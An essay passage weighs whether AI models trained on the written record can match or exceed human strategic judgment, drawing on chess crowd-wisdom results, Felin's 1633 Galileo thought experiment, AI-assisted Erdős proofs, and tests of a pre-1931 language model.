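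Conventional advice can still be better than a typical author's advice. If 101 advisers each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in chess in 2024. A model they trained only on games by weak players, rated up to 1,000, played at a level of about 1,500 when it chose its most probable move. The weak players blundered in different positions, so the most common move was usually sound. A similar model trained on games by stronger players, whose mistakes were less varied, did not surpass them.

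Strategists' mistakes are probably less independent than chess players', because strategists read the same books, hire the same consultants and draw the same lesson from the last famous success. Where they share an error, the most common advice includes it. A model trained on their writings should therefore be better than most strategists at avoiding careless or idiosyncratic mistakes, but no better at avoiding the ones they share. If hardly anyone in politics knows which messages persuade, as the practitioners' study suggests, their writings don't contain the answer, and a model can't recover it by averaging them.

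### A model trained in 1633

Felin thinks there is a more fundamental problem than errors in the record. He imagines a language model in 1633 that could only restate the accepted view, so it would have called Galileo's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun delusional. He believes strategy has the same problem, because a valuable strategy usually rests on a belief that most people think is wrong.

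He supports this with two studies of start-ups. Bonelli found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools shifted their investments towards companies resembling past successes. They got better at predicting ordinary results but were less likely to back the unusual ventures that occasionally become enormous. Gius found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. If that holds widely, a system that looks for consensus would tend to pass over the options most likely to succeed.

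Csaszar replies that people, too, learn only from past experience. He expects AI to find new ideas by searching far more combinations than people can, by having several systems criticize one another, and by combining language models with other kinds of reasoning and prediction software. Lakhani adds that most innovation recombines what already exists, and that even the Wright brothers drew on 30 years of other people's research and failures.

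Csaszar's reply is right about the source of the information, and the 1633 example is weaker than it looks. The scientific literature by then included Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo's *Dialogue*, published the year before, so the model's training data would have contained the case for a moving Earth. The model might well have repeated the majority view, but most astronomers held that view too. Felin is comparing an average response from a model with one of the most exceptional people of the century.

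But Galileo also had a telescope, and with it he saw that Venus goes through phases like the Moon's, which the old Earth-centred system could not explain. People learn from the past, but they can also make new observations to decide between their ideas. A model can do this if it runs experiments or its users run them for it, but not if it only reads. The dispute therefore comes back to feedback, because the important difference between learners is whether they can test their ideas.

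In mathematics, AI can find new solutions by testing its attempts. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), AI systems at Google DeepMind solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. No text contained those solutions, so Felin's claim is too strong as a claim about what language models can produce. But the system could discard failed proofs because it worked with Lean, a program that checks them. The same article describes a paper on quantum gravity that a physicist wrote with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. No program can check such a theory, and physicists are divided over it. Strategy is closer to this second case. Searching through millions of plans, as Csaszar proposes, would certainly produce some excellent ones, but someone would still have to recognize them.

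### Testing the backward-looking claim

Felin suggests that researchers could test his thought experiment with models trained only on old text. He is confident of the result, but his essay reports no such test. Yakura and colleagues note that telling a modern model to forget what happened after a certain date doesn't work reliably, so the models have to be trained on old text alone.

Levine and colleagues gave their pre-1931 model, talkie, nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar drop for models trained on historical text, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly flat. These early results confirm that the models' knowledge ends where it should. They don't show that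 the models are worse at predicting events than people were at the time, and some of the effect may come from new names and vocabulary.

A question about war is closer to strategy. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answer described a second world war as unlikely, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The answer did warn of trouble between China and Japan, and between Italy and Yugoslavia. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and Italy took part in the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1941. The answer seems respectable for 1930, when plenty of statesmen expected peace. But it is a single answer, and the training data accidentally included some later text, which gave talkie a few details of the war.

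Talkie also provides slight evidence that such models can do more than restate their sources. After seeing a few example programs in Python, a language invented around 1990, it could sometimes write a correct new one. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were this simple, and models trained on modern text did far better.

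To test such a model properly, researchers would ask it hundreds of questions about the years after its cutoff and compare its answers with forecasts that diplomats, bankers and journalists published at the time. Talkie is probably too weak for a fair comparison, since it is small and was trained on error-filled scans of old print. A poor score would be weak evidence about what a much larger model could learn from the same books.

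### If AI only matches people

Suppose AI systems learn enough from the written record to match skilled human strategists, and then stop improving at strategy while they keep improving at mathematics. Their strategic judgment would lag behind their mathematics, as the argument predicts, but human leaders would have no advantage over AI.

AI that matched human strategic judgment would also change a good deal. Skilled strategists are scarce, so most small parties and companies do without one, and even a prime minister can give only a few decisions a week her full attention. An AI system could give thousands of decisions that attention at once. It could also beat opponents with equally good judgment by being much better at programming or persuasion. Barak and Edelman's human chief executive, who relies on AI engineers and advisers, would still choose a strategy as well as a rival firm's AI,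 but more slowly.

The AI risk described in the LessWrong essay comes from systems that outperform the best human groups at strategy. A system that only equals a skilled individual doesn't reach that threshold, although many copies working together might. Copies of one model would add speed and thoroughness more reliably than judgment, since they have all learned from the same record. If they wrongly learned from it that voters forgive broken promises, rival parties using the model might all make that mistake at the same election.
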